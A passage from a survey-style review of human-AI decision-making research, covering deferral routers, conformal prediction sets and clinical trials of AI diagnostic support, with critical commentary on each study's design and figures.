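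Showing the prediction lowered accuracy overall. When the prediction was the only message, it raised accuracy by 5.1 points on pictures the AI got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on pictures the AI got wrong. The loss was larger because people and the AI tended to struggle with the same pictures. Most people already agreed with the AI on pictures it got right, so the prediction could change few answers. On pictures it got wrong, people were close to guessing and easier to sway.

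The choice of pictures exaggerated the harm. The researchers picked the 80 pictures so that the AI was right on exactly half, but it was right on 57.7% of all the pictures the router deferred. At that rate, the same gains and losses would lower accuracy by about 0.7 points instead of 1.8, and showing the prediction would help if the AI was right on more than 63%. Hiding the prediction makes sense mainly because a good router defers cases where it is of little use.

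A similar adjustment suggests that this router added almost nothing to team accuracy. If people did as well on ordinary deferred pictures as they did in the experiment, they would be right on about 60%, two points more than the AI. Since only 1% of the pictures were deferred, that would raise overall accuracy by 0.02 points. Practised volunteers or rangers might do better than people from Prolific. Two specialists who took the same test also did better when they knew about the deferral, although the other messages affected them somewhat differently.

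Knowing an AI has abstained can also do harm. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which clinicians judged written descriptions of patients. Some saw every AI prediction, while others saw only those likely to help them. Withholding the rest partly reversed the harm that inaccurate predictions did to treatment decisions. But when clinicians learned that the AI had abstained, they missed significantly more patients who had the condition. They may have taken the abstention to mean the AI had found nothing wrong. The system limited the advice clinicians saw but didn't reduce their workload, because they still decided every case.

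In both experiments, people who knew about a deferral behaved differently from people working alone. The theory of strict sets assumes no such difference, and so does training routers on the usual data.

### Delegation to people who know their strengths

The Serengeti router used only the AI's score. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested one that also used an estimate of how well a person would do on each case. They used the same noisy photographs as Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez. One neural network, a DenseNet-161 (a 2017 design), classified the photograph, and another predicted whether a person would classify it correctly. The router sent the photograph to the AI or the person, whichever had the higher estimated chance of being right.

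The 196 participants each classified 20 photographs. Two groups received only photographs that the router had delegated to people, but only one of them knew this. The third group worked alone on photographs drawn at random.

| | Delegated, told | Delegated, not told | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.5% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Task satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.62 | 3.35 |
| Belief in own ability (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.37 | 4.63 |

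The AI was right on 75.8% of all the test photographs but only 60% of the delegated ones. When people answered the delegated photographs and the AI answered the rest, the team was right on 80.0%. This is complementarity, since the team did better than either the AI or people alone. These figures imply that the router delegated only about one photograph in six.

It is less clear that delegation improved anyone's performance. The first two groups classified photographs selected because people find them easy, and the third did not, which alone could explain the whole 17-point gap. Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to people's greater confidence in their own ability, but easier photographs would raise both confidence and accuracy. A control group that classified the delegated photographs before any mention of AI wouldn't settle this, because the uninformed group did nearly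 the same thing. The experiment does show that the router could pick out photographs that suited people.

Telling people about the delegation made no significant difference in Hemmer and colleagues' experiment, whereas it helped in the Serengeti experiment. The two results are compatible, because a study with about 65 people in each group could easily have missed an effect of three points. A message that prompts people to concentrate may also help less with photographs they already find easy.

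### When one decision limits the next

A router can treat each photograph separately, but a clinic assigning patients to appointments has to consider them together, because giving one patient the last Monday slot may leave another with no time they can attend. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) presents CoMatch, a system designed for this kind of problem.

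CoMatch estimates how likely each patient is to attend each slot. It assigns n − b of the n patients itself, choosing the assignments with the highest total estimate that keep every slot within capacity, and the person places the other b patients in the remaining slots. Because b = 0 leaves every patient to the algorithm and b = n leaves every patient to the person, the best value of b is at least as good on average as either alone, by the same containment argument that applies to strict sets. CoMatch finds that value by trial, favouring values that have done well so far and those it has rarely tried.

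In the experiment, 800 people from Prolific completed 6,400 tasks, each with 20 patients and ten slots that could take two patients. CoMatch left them between 5 and 20 patients to place. The resulting assignments were better than those made by either the participants or the algorithm alone.

However, the design gave people a large advantage. They saw accurate estimates of attendance in a coloured grid, while the researchers deliberately gave the algorithm inaccurate ones. This was meant to imitate staff who know more than the software, but staff in a real clinic aren't given that knowledge in a grid. Participants also had only two minutes per task, which left six seconds per patient for someone placing all 20 and twelve for someone placing ten. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from having more time per patient, which would be a real advantage of routing wherever staff are overworked.

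### Automating the clear cases

Those studies compare routing with unaided people. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough comparison with people who have advice. Its 100 participants, all university students, solved ten difficult visual puzzles, each with eight possible answers. Each group of 20 either worked alone or saw the AI's answer, with or without further information such as an explanation. The researchers chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

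People alone were right 24.6% of the time. The four groups with AI support scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, and the differences among them could easily be due to chance. People who saw the AI's probability for every answer scored highest, but about the same as the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if the system had answered some puzzles by itself. They replaced the participant's answer with the AI's whenever the AI's top probability exceeded the next one by more than 10 percentage points. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%.

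| | People with probabilities | With selective automation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 75.8% | 95.0% |
| Found the right answer when it was wrong | 37.5% | 31.2% |
| Overall accuracy | 60.5% | 69.5% |

Automation gained 11.5 points by preventing people from overruling right answers and lost 2.5 by preventing some successful corrections. This fits the results with strict sets, where people also did better when they couldn't choose an answer outside a short list.

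The 69.5% benchmark, though, is closer to a mixture of automation and lenient advice than to pure routing. The calculation reused the answers of the same 20 people, who had seen the AI's probabilities for every puzzle, including those the rule left to them. A pure router would have given them those puzzles with no help, and unaided people did very badly on this task. The benchmark also uses only ten puzzles, and because the rule depended only on the puzzles, it automated the same ones for all 20 people. Ten different puzzles could give a noticeably different result.

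Another experiment in the paper shows where such a rule would fail. Eighty participants answered logic questions from the LSAT, a law school entrance test, with help from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six of the ten questions. It often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so a rule based on the gap between probabilities would have left some of those questions to the AI. People who read its explanations, which a pure router would not have shown them, were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 60% for the AI alone and 47.0% for people who saw its probabilities.

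### Deferral combined with conformal sets

A designer can combine routing with prediction sets. Babbar and colleagues proposed a method called D-CP, in which the system defers the cases that suit the person and shows a conformal set for the others.

1. Train a classifier and a router together, using the method of Mozannar and Sontag.
2. Run the router on the calibration cases and drop those it would defer.
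3. Compute the conformal threshold from the cases that remain.
4. For a new case, either defer it to the person without suggestions or show the person a set built with that threshold.

Dropping the deferred cases from the calibration data in step 2 keeps the coverage guarantee valid for the cases that receive sets, because the remaining calibration cases still resemble them. The guarantee does not apply to the deferred cases. Dropping cases also leaves less data for calibration, so a router that defers 20% of cases needs about 25% more calibration data for equally stable coverage.

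Unlike ordinary routing, D-CP has the person decide every case. The router only chooses whether the person gets advice, so D-CP can make the work easier but doesn't reduce the number of cases the person handles. To reduce that number too, a designer could let the system automatically accept the label when a prediction set contains only one.

Deferring hard cases to a person should make the prediction sets for the remaining cases smaller. Babbar and colleagues tested this on the CIFAR-100 photographs, using a simulated person who is right 70% of the time.

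| Share deferred | Mean RAPS set | Mean set with the simplest score | AI accuracy on the rest | Routing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.75 | 3.26 | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| 5% | 3.22 | 2.48 | 68.4% | 68.0% |
| 10% | 2.81 | 2.13 | 69.9% | 70.0% |
| 20% | 2.36 | 2.07 | 73.0% | 72.3% |

The last column shows the accuracy of plain routing, where the AI answers the remaining photographs alone. The average set size falls from 3.75 labels to 2.36 for two reasons. Hard photographs tend to have long sets, so removing them lowers the average even if no other set changes. The threshold also becomes stricter, which shortens the remaining sets. The table doesn't separate the two effects, and only the stricter threshold makes any individual photograph easier for the person.

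Babbar and colleagues also give a theorem for conformal scores that rank labels purely by the classifier's probabilities, as the simplest score does but RAPS does not. According to the theorem, if the classifier's expected loss is lower on the cases it keeps than on all cases, the sets for the kept cases contain fewer wrong labels on average.

The proof has a gap. It moves from a higher average probability for the true label to a stricter threshold, but the threshold depends on the hardest cases that remain and not on the average. Suppose a classifier gives the true label these probabilities:

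| Type of case | Share of cases | Probability of true label |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | .90 |
| Medium | 11% | .60 |
| Hard | 9% | .20 |

On the hard cases, two wrong labels have probabilities of .50 and .30, and the true label has .20. For 90% coverage, the sets need only include labels with a probability of at least .60, so no set contains a wrong label. If the router defers all the medium cases, the average probability of the true label in the remaining cases rises from .80 to .83, and the average loss, measured by the usual training loss, also falls. But hard cases now make up just over 10% of the remaining cases, so 90% coverage requires including labels with probabilities down to .20. Each hard case's set then includes both wrong labels.

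The theorem's conclusion holds if the router removes the cases with the worst scores, as in Babbar and colleagues' illustration. A router that accounts for the person's skill might not remove those cases, because it should keep a hard case if the person would do even worse on it, as in the melanoma example of Madras and colleagues. The shorter sets on CIFAR-100 are therefore good evidence that the method works on that dataset, but they don't guarantee that it will work elsewhere.

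### Testing the combination on people

In their second experiment, Babbar and colleagues compared D-CP with ordinary conformal sets, using RAPS with a target coverage of 90% for both. They split 60 people into two groups, one for each method, and both groups classified the same 15 photographs. For a picture of a cockroach, one group saw only "cockroach", and the other saw that label plus spider, rocket, lizard and otter. For deferred photographs, the D-CP group read a message saying that the classifier was very unsure and was leaving the answer to them to avoid misleading them.

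| | D-CP | Sets alone | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all photographs | .76 | .67 | .002 |
| Accuracy, the 12 not deferred | .88 | .81 | .058 |
| Usefulness (1 to 10) | 7.93 | 6.32 | < .001 |
| Trust (1 to 10) | 8.00 | 6.87 | .006 |

The choice of photographs favoured D-CP in two ways. The researchers picked three deferred photographs where the ordinary set omitted the true label, so the ordinary sets missed it on 20% of all the photographs, twice the target rate. They drew the other 12 only from photographs where D-CP gave a shorter set and both sets contained the true label. A fair sample would also include deferred photographs where the ordinary set would have helped, and non-deferred photographs where the two sets were identical.

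Even so, people usually chose from the set when it left out the true label. On the three deferred photographs, people with ordinary sets chose a wrong label from the set 93% of the time. People without a set were right only about 28% of the time on those photographs, based on the accuracies in the table. The three photographs account for a little over a third of the nine-point difference. The rest came from the 12 photographs with shorter sets, where people chose a wrong label from the set 6% of the time with D-CP and 19% of the time with ordinary sets.

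The benefit came mainly from photographs that were hard for the classifier to label, where accuracy was .67 with D-CP and .55 with sets alone. On the easiest third, people with ordinary sets did slightly better (.87 against .83), though the difference could be due to chance. Adding deferral seems worthwhile when the sets would otherwise be long or wrong, which are the cases Babbar and colleagues intended it for. But the experiment didn't test routing without sets, in which the AI answers some photographs by itself, so it can't show whether the sets were needed.

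### No direct contest between routing and sets

None of these experiments compares plain routing against prediction sets using the same classifier and the same pool of people. The closest available comparison is between studies that used the same noisy photographs.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing (Hemmer and colleagues) | 67.1% | 75.8% | 80.0% |
| Strict sets, simulated people (De Toni and colleagues) | 77.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% |
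| Lenient sets, replayed answers (Giacchetta and colleagues) | 77.2% | 84.8% | about 85.5% |

The team beat the AI alone by 4.2 points with routing, 6.2 with strict sets and less than 1 with lenient sets. The theory predicts this order, but the comparison is weak. The routing study used a classifier about ten points less accurate than the simulation's, and its participants also did worse alone. The figure for strict sets comes from a model that overestimates how well people choose. A fair trial would randomly assign people to a router or strict sets, both built from the same classifier, and count the hours they spent as well as their correct answers.

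### Deciding whose answers to count

When several people are available, conformal sets can also help choose among them. The method in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* first collects an answer from each expert and discards any answer outside the set. It then scores each label in the set by how well the remaining answers fit that label being true. It uses each expert's confusion matrix to find p, the probability that the expert would give that answer if the label were true, and multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), across experts.

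Suppose the set is "dog, wolf" and three experts answer dog, wolf and fox. The method drops "fox", which is outside the set. The expert who answered "dog" gives that answer for 80% of dogs and 20% of wolves, and the expert who answered "wolf" gives that answer for 30% of dogs and 70% of wolves. Multiplying the odds gives 4 × 0.43 = 1.7 for dog and 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.6 for wolf, so dog is the working answer. The method then keeps only the experts whose probability for that label exceeds one half, here the one who said "dog", and combines their answers, typically by majority vote.

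In simulations using real people's answers to two collections of photographs, this method did better than using a random group of experts. However, it needs an answer from every expert before it can choose among them, so it doesn't save any work. The supporting theory treats the experts' answers as independent, and its comparison with the full list of labels also assumes α = 0, meaning that the set always contains the true label. Experts with the same training often make the same mistakes, which would make the combined odds more extreme than they should be.

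### Sets that start from the person's own list

*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) reverses the usual order. The person first proposes a set of plausible labels, H, and the AI then removes some labels and adds others to produce a final set, C. Both therefore contribute their knowledge to every case, which routing doesn't allow. Because the person proposes H before seeing the AI's view, the AI can't anchor that first judgment.

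The designer sets two limits and looks for the smallest sets that respect them:

P(true label not in C | true label in H) ≤ ε

P(true label in C | true label not in H) ≥ 1 − δ

One condition is that the AI drops at most a fraction ε of the true labels that the person had found. A second is that it fails to add at most a fraction δ of those the person missed. If the person's set contains the true label 80% of the time, then ε = .05 and δ = .30 give a final coverage of at least .80 × .95 + .20 × .70 = .90.

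Noorani and colleagues prove that the best sets use two thresholds on the label's probability, one for labels the person proposed and another for labels the person did not. Suppose the AI keeps a proposed label if its probability is at least .10 and adds a new one if its probability is at least .30. For photo B, a person who heard a howl proposes wolf and coyote. The AI drops coyote (.06) and adds dog (.50). For photo C, the person proposes coyote and fox. The AI keeps both and adds dog (.30) but leaves out wolf (.28). A single threshold could not have produced this set, because fox is less probable than wolf.

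The method finds the thresholds by splitting the calibration cases according to whether the person's set contained the truth, then applying the usual conformal calculation to each part. This requires past cases with recorded human sets, including enough in which the person's set missed the truth. It also requires people to keep proposing sets as they did before, but someone who notices that the AI is good at adding missing labels might start proposing shorter sets.

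For that situation, there is a version that adjusts the thresholds after every case. Here b is the threshold for labels that the person proposed, on a scale where a higher value lets in less probable labels. After each case in which the person's set contained the truth, the new threshold is

b + η(1{AI dropped the true label} − ε)

where η sets the size of the steps. With ε = .05, one wrongly dropped label raises the threshold as much as 19 correct decisions lower it, so the error rate settles near 5%. The threshold for added labels works in the same way.

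In tests on images, medical text and numerical predictions, Noorani and colleagues could tune the two limits so that the joint sets had higher coverage than either partner's own sets, were smaller, or both. The tests measured only the sets, and someone still has to pick a final answer from them. The approach also requires more human work than any other considered here, because the person must think through every case before the AI contributes.

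*Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, extends the idea to a conversation. In each round, the person sends a message and a set of candidate answers, and the AI replies with a message and a revised set. The person decides when to stop. Because the person's set can change between rounds, the user has to specify when the AI is responsible for keeping the correct answer in its own set. The rule might apply whenever the person's current set contains that answer, only if the person has included it two rounds in a row, or if the person has included it at any point. A broader rule protects more of the person's correct suggestions but can make the AI's sets longer.

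The researchers tested this with language models standing in for people in medical diagnosis, and with real crowdworkers on picture puzzles. The system kept both kinds of error close to the chosen limits, and tightening or loosening the limits changed people's final accuracy in predictable ways. This goes further than the 2025 tests by connecting the limits to people's decisions. However, the thresholds can adapt only if the system receives the right answer after each problem, which is harder to arrange in a clinic than for picture puzzles.

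## Studies with clinicians given lists or single answers

Most participants in the experiments with prediction sets were paid online volunteers who named animals, objects or emotions. Clinicians may react differently to the same displays. They already know the labels, so a list saves them less searching, and they may be more willing to overrule advice. Doctors and medical classifiers often learn from the same kinds of scans and records, so they may also make the same mistakes. In the theory of fixed lists, greater skill makes a longer list worthwhile, but any list helps less when the person and the classifier make the same errors.

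### One diagnosis compared with several

Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, had 62 cardiologists interpret electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. One group saw a single suggested diagnosis and the other saw a set of possible diagnoses. The researchers also tested written explanations of the advice. No experiment with online participants appears to have compared a single label with a prediction set since 2024.

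Cardiologists were significantly more accurate with sets than with single answers. The effect size was .53 on complex cases and .67 among cardiologists with less than ten years' experience. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of .53 means the average cardiologist with sets did better than about 70% of those with single answers. These effects are close to the .4 to .7 advantage of conformal sets over top-3 lists in the online trial. Explanations also helped, with an effect size of .62.

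These estimates are imprecise. If each group had 31 cardiologists, the 95% interval around .53 would run from about 0 to 1, and the interval for the less experienced cardiologists would be wider. The study also used a Wizard-of-Oz design, in which researchers control advice that participants believe comes from a working AI. The result therefore shows how cardiologists respond to sets but doesn't test a coverage guarantee. A hospital's own classifier might produce longer sets or leave out the right diagnosis more often.

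The results of these comparisons depend heavily on how often each display is right, as a 2017 experiment shows. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues asked 30 junior doctors at a Czech hospital, half of them training in cardiology, to read the same 100 ECGs three times. The doctors read them once with no suggestion, once with a single suggestion that the researchers made wrong for half of the ECGs, and once with four suggestions that always included the right one.

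The table converts the published odds ratios into accuracies for a doctor who would be right half the time unaided.

| Suggestions shown | Odds of a right answer, relative to no suggestion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One, wrong | 0.7 | 42% |
| None | 1.0 | 50% |
| Four, including the right one | 3.2 | 76% |
| One, right | 7.8 | 89% |

When half of the single suggestions are wrong, this doctor averages 65% with one suggestion and 76% with four. The doctor would do as well with one suggestion as with four if the single suggestion were right about 73% of the time. Many classifiers are more accurate than that, so the experiment doesn't show that ECG machines should list four diagnoses.

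The design favoured the list in other ways. The doctors had to pick one of the four suggestions, so a random guess would be right a quarter of the time, whereas in the other readings they could write any diagnosis. The reading with four suggestions always came last, when the doctors had already seen every ECG twice, though four weeks separated the readings and nobody received feedback. The researchers set no time limit and did not record how long the doctors took.

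The figures for single suggestions are more useful because they show how far medical training protects against bad advice. The doctors accepted nearly 90% of the right suggestions. Those training in cardiology accepted 31% of the wrong ones and the other doctors accepted 42%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did worse with a wrong suggestion than with none, as did the online participants who saw a wrong label for a corrupted photograph.

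### When doctors reject a right answer

A 2026 experiment by Tobias Grundgeiger and colleagues, presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, shows the opposite problem. According to *AI-Supported Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, OwnYourAI's summary of the study, 58 physicians, most of them early in their careers, read ECGs under five conditions. The support was always a single correct diagnosis. In some conditions it came with markings on the relevant parts of the trace, and in some the physicians studied the ECG before seeing the diagnosis.

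| Support | Accuracy | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 85 |
| Diagnosis, shown at once | 75% | 86 |
| Diagnosis and markings, shown at once | 76% | 101 |
| Diagnosis, after a first look | 70% | 57 |
| Diagnosis and markings, after a first look | 78% | 65 |

All four kinds of support raised accuracy, but physicians still answered wrongly in at least 22% of the cases where the correct answer was on the screen. Strict use would have prevented those errors, though it would look worse if the AI were sometimes wrong. When physicians looked at the case before seeing the support, their times were surprisingly short for a procedure with an extra step, unless timing began only when the support appeared.

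The experiment compares ways of presenting one answer, since no group saw a list. The University of Würzburg's *Clinician-AI Protocols* describes a planned follow-up that will use more realistic cases and vary the reliability of the support. The follow-up will better test whether looking at the ECG first helps doctors reject bad advice.

*Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection* (2026) also tested single answers, from a working model called MyoECG. Six cardiologists with 3 to 11 years of experience read ECGs alone, then read them again with the AI's diagnosis and a probability. Their average accuracy, sensitivity and specificity rose. On 100 patients with one of three types of heart muscle disease, the estimated gain in accuracy was 13.5 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a loss of 1.6 to a gain of 28.6. Some of the gain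 may also come from reading each ECG twice. A set of two disease types would have been a natural third display to test in uncertain cases.

Advice can also help by organising information instead of naming an answer. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), clinicians judged simulated medical emergencies with no AI, with an AI summary of the patient's information, or with the summary and a recommendation. Accuracy differed across the three conditions (p = .01), but adding a recommendation to the summary made no clear difference (p = .15). Whether the recommendation was right also had no detectable effect on accuracy, unlike in the ECG experiment with deliberately wrong suggestions.

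### Probabilities for every skin diagnosis

*Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition* (Tschandl and colleagues, 2020) compared richer forms of AI support. About 300 readers, most of them doctors, chose among seven diagnoses for magnified photographs of skin lesions, first alone and then with the support. The systematic review *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* lists three kinds: a probability for each diagnosis, a single probability that the lesion was malignant, or similar images from a database. The classifier was a ResNet34, a 2015 network design, trained on 8,012 images.

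The doctors' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw a probability for each diagnosis. This is a large effect among professionals, but it doesn't show that lists are better than single recommendations, because no group saw only the top diagnosis. The malignancy score and the similar images brought no clear improvement. The doctors had to choose a specific diagnosis, and a high malignancy score doesn't distinguish a melanoma from a basal cell carcinoma, since both are malignant.

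The display always listed all seven diagnoses, so a coverage guarantee would have added nothing. The probabilities could still mislead doctors, and when the researchers deliberately made the AI's advice wrong, doctors at every level of experience, including experts, became less accurate.

Newer models have replaced the 2020 classifier. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, 41 readers diagnosed images from a pool of 1,511 using the same seven categories, and AI help raised their accuracy by 11%. The systematic review also includes a study by Muñoz-López and colleagues that used the top three diagnoses for real teledermatology patients in Chile. Neither study appears to have used the same model to compare showing one diagnosis with showing several.

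### Ten labels and a search box

Some medical tasks have far too many possible labels to fit on one screen. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) studied the labelling of terms in doctors' notes. Researchers use these labels to search patient records. The vocabulary has more than 400,000 labels, and the notes are full of ambiguous shorthand. "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis, mental status or medical student.

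Eighteen clinicians from nine American institutions each worked for about eight hours. The system helped them in two ways:

- **Ten suggested labels:** After the clinician highlighted a phrase, the system listed ten possible labels next to a search box.
- **Pre-filled annotations:** The system highlighted a phrase and chose its label, and the clinician could accept both with one click, change the label or reject the annotation.

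Levy and colleagues deliberately varied the quality of both the label lists and the pre-filled annotations. When the right label was missing from a list, clinicians usually noticed and searched for it, but they tended to settle for a poor substitute if they had good reason to expect the right label to be there. They corrected wrong labels in pre-filled annotations but were slightly more reluctant to reject a badly chosen phrase, and they did less to find further phrases themselves. In exit surveys, they still described themselves as thorough.

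The pre-filled annotations and the lists differed in more than the number of labels, so this result doesn't show that ten suggestions are better than one. The pre-filled annotations covered common terms that usually have only one label, such as "hypertension". They also marked which phrases to label, whereas the lists appeared only after the clinician had chosen a phrase. Clinicians may have lost initiative because phrases were already chosen for them, not because they saw one label instead of ten.

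The lists had a fixed length and no coverage guarantee, and the suggestions date from a time when existing systems labelled only about half the terms in a note fully correctly. The more lasting result is that clinicians who had done well on the task earlier were no less prone to misplaced trust or loss of initiative. Expertise therefore seems to do little to stop clinicians from accepting a plausible list that lacks the right answer.

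### Lists of diagnoses from a language model

In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2025), McDuff and colleagues tested a large language model that Google had built to list possible diagnoses from a written description of a patient. Twenty clinicians worked on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two clinicians read each case, and each first wrote a list of up to ten diagnoses unaided. One then revised their list using search engines and other standard resources, while the other could also question the model.

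| | Right diagnosis in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Clinicians unaided | about 35% |
| Clinicians with search | 44.4% |
| Clinicians with search and the model | 51.7% |
| Model alone | 59.1% |

Clinicians who used the model scored about seven points higher than those who used search, and both groups took about seven minutes per case. But clinicians with the model scored about seven points lower than the model alone, so they did not achieve complementarity. They could have matched the model by copying its list. The online trial had the same result on comments from Reddit.

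These percentages measure how often the clinician's final list included the true diagnosis. A doctor who listed it tenth scored the same as one who listed it first. The experiment therefore shows that a model can help doctors think of more possibilities, but not whether it helps them choose the right one. The model's list had no guaranteed error rate, and no group saw only the model's first diagnosis.

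More recently, researchers working with language models have tried to reduce the number of answers that doctors check. *Clinicians need to review only half of LLM outputs* (2026) describes SCOUT, a randomised crossover trial that a researcher from Fuwai Hospital in Beijing presented at the August 2026 congress of the European Society of Cardiology. The main finding was that reviewing half of the model's outputs, a form of routing, was enough to preserve diagnostic accuracy.

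### A list for real emergency patients

Doctors in an emergency department have to gather the relevant facts while looking after several other patients, whereas written cases present them all at once. *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) reports DDX-BRO, a trial in four Swiss emergency departments. The departments alternated between usual care and using Isabel Pro, software that lists possible diagnoses for the symptoms a doctor enters. The 1,204 patients had abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting or vague symptoms such as weakness, all of which have many possible causes.

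The main outcome was a sign of a possible diagnostic problem within 14 days: a changed diagnosis, unscheduled medical care, an unexpected transfer to intensive care, or death.

| | With the list | Usual care | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sign of trouble | 18% | 18% | 0.96 (0.71 to 1.30) |
| Changed diagnosis | 7% | 9% | 0.73 (0.47 to 1.13) |
| Unscheduled care | 12% | 11% | 1.21 (0.84 to 1.74) |

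The list had no detectable effect on the main outcome. The interval is consistent with a fall from 18% to about 14%, but a larger benefit is unlikely. Costs were similar, and the median stay was 4.5 hours with the list and 4.7 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The trial provides weaker evidence about diagnostic accuracy. Patients often seek more care for reasons unrelated to a wrong diagnosis, and when specialists reviewed a sample of records, they found a missed diagnostic opportunity in only 54% of the patients with a sign of a possible diagnostic problem. A changed diagnosis is closer to the team accuracy that other experiments measure. The interval for the list's effect on this outcome runs from roughly half the odds to slightly higher odds, so the list could have prevented some errors without the trial detecting the benefit.

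The benefit was small at best, perhaps because the lists did little to broaden the range of diagnoses that doctors considered, which is Isabel Pro's purpose. In the list group, 79% of patients left with no alternative diagnosis on record, compared with 78% under usual care. Doctors may have considered the suggestions and ruled them out. They also discussed every patient with a senior colleague, who could have suggested some of the same diagnoses.

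Timing might matter too. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues) cites earlier research in which physicians were more accurate if they saw a list of suggestions at the start of an encounter. In DDX-BRO, doctors consulted the software after taking the history and examining the patient, when they may already have settled on an explanation. Hautz and colleagues leave open whether that was early enough.

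Isabel Pro is not a conformal predictor, so the accuracy of its lists is not guaranteed for these patients. A 2016 meta-analysis put the accuracy of its suggestions at 89%, but that is an average from other studies. The trial compared a list with no list, so it doesn't show whether a single suggestion would have done better or worse than the list.

### Medical prediction sets without clinicians

Apart from the study with 62 cardiologists, recent medical work on conformal sets mostly evaluates the sets themselves. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) applied them to four cancer classification tasks. When the model's top label was wrong, the set still contained the correct label 79.7% of the time. For one breast cancer patient, the set listed three subtypes that differed in the status of HER2, a protein that guides treatment. This difference suggested a need for further testing.

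This "rescue rate" sounds like a benefit to doctors, but it mostly restates coverage. If every set includes the top label, the rate is

(coverage − accuracy) / (1 − accuracy)

A classifier with 80% accuracy and sets with 95% coverage has a rescue rate of 75%, because the top label is wrong in 20 of every 100 cases and the set contains the right label in 15 of those. The rate doesn't measure whether a doctor can find the right label in the set, and longer sets raise it. It also leaves out cases where the top label was right and the extra labels might lead a doctor away from it.

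*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* comes closer to clinical judgment but does not measure clinicians' decisions. Several experts labeled each image of cervical cells, and the researchers compared the diagnoses that at least one expert found plausible with sets from three conformal methods and three neural networks. The conformal sets reliably contained the true class but often added classes that experts considered unlikely, which can waste a specialist's attention even when the sets achieve their promised coverage.

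Small hospitals may not get the promised coverage either. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that clinicians could rely on too few calibration cases because the usual guarantee holds for any number of them. Coverage at any one hospital could still fall short, as with the nine calibration photos. With 50 calibration patients and a 90% target, about one hospital in nine would have long-run coverage below 85%.

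### Effects that change with use

Clinicians would use such a system for years, and their response to it may change. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them in medicine. Only 51 of the 274 dealt with changes in people's behaviour as they gained experience with the algorithm.

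Wang and Baiocchi divide the total effect of assistance into two parts. The immediate effect is the change when a person first gets help, and the habituation effect is the further change after repeated use. Suppose a single suggestion raises a doctor's accuracy by ten points at first, but growing over-reliance later lowers it by six. The lasting gain is then four points, but a one-day study would measure only the initial ten-point gain. They also define a skilling effect, the difference between a person who has lost the help after long use and one who never had it.

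A skilling effect could have hidden a benefit in DDX-BRO. If doctors learned to consider more diagnoses while they had the software and kept the habit when it was switched off, care would have improved in the periods both with and without it. To separate these effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some clinicians the assistance throughout, giving others none, and having the rest start and stop using it on different dates.

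The framework covers single recommendations, but habituation could matter even more for prediction sets, because doctors need feedback to learn how much to trust a short set. Sets could therefore look worse than single answers in the first week and better after a year. Alternatively, doctors under time pressure might stop reading past the first label.
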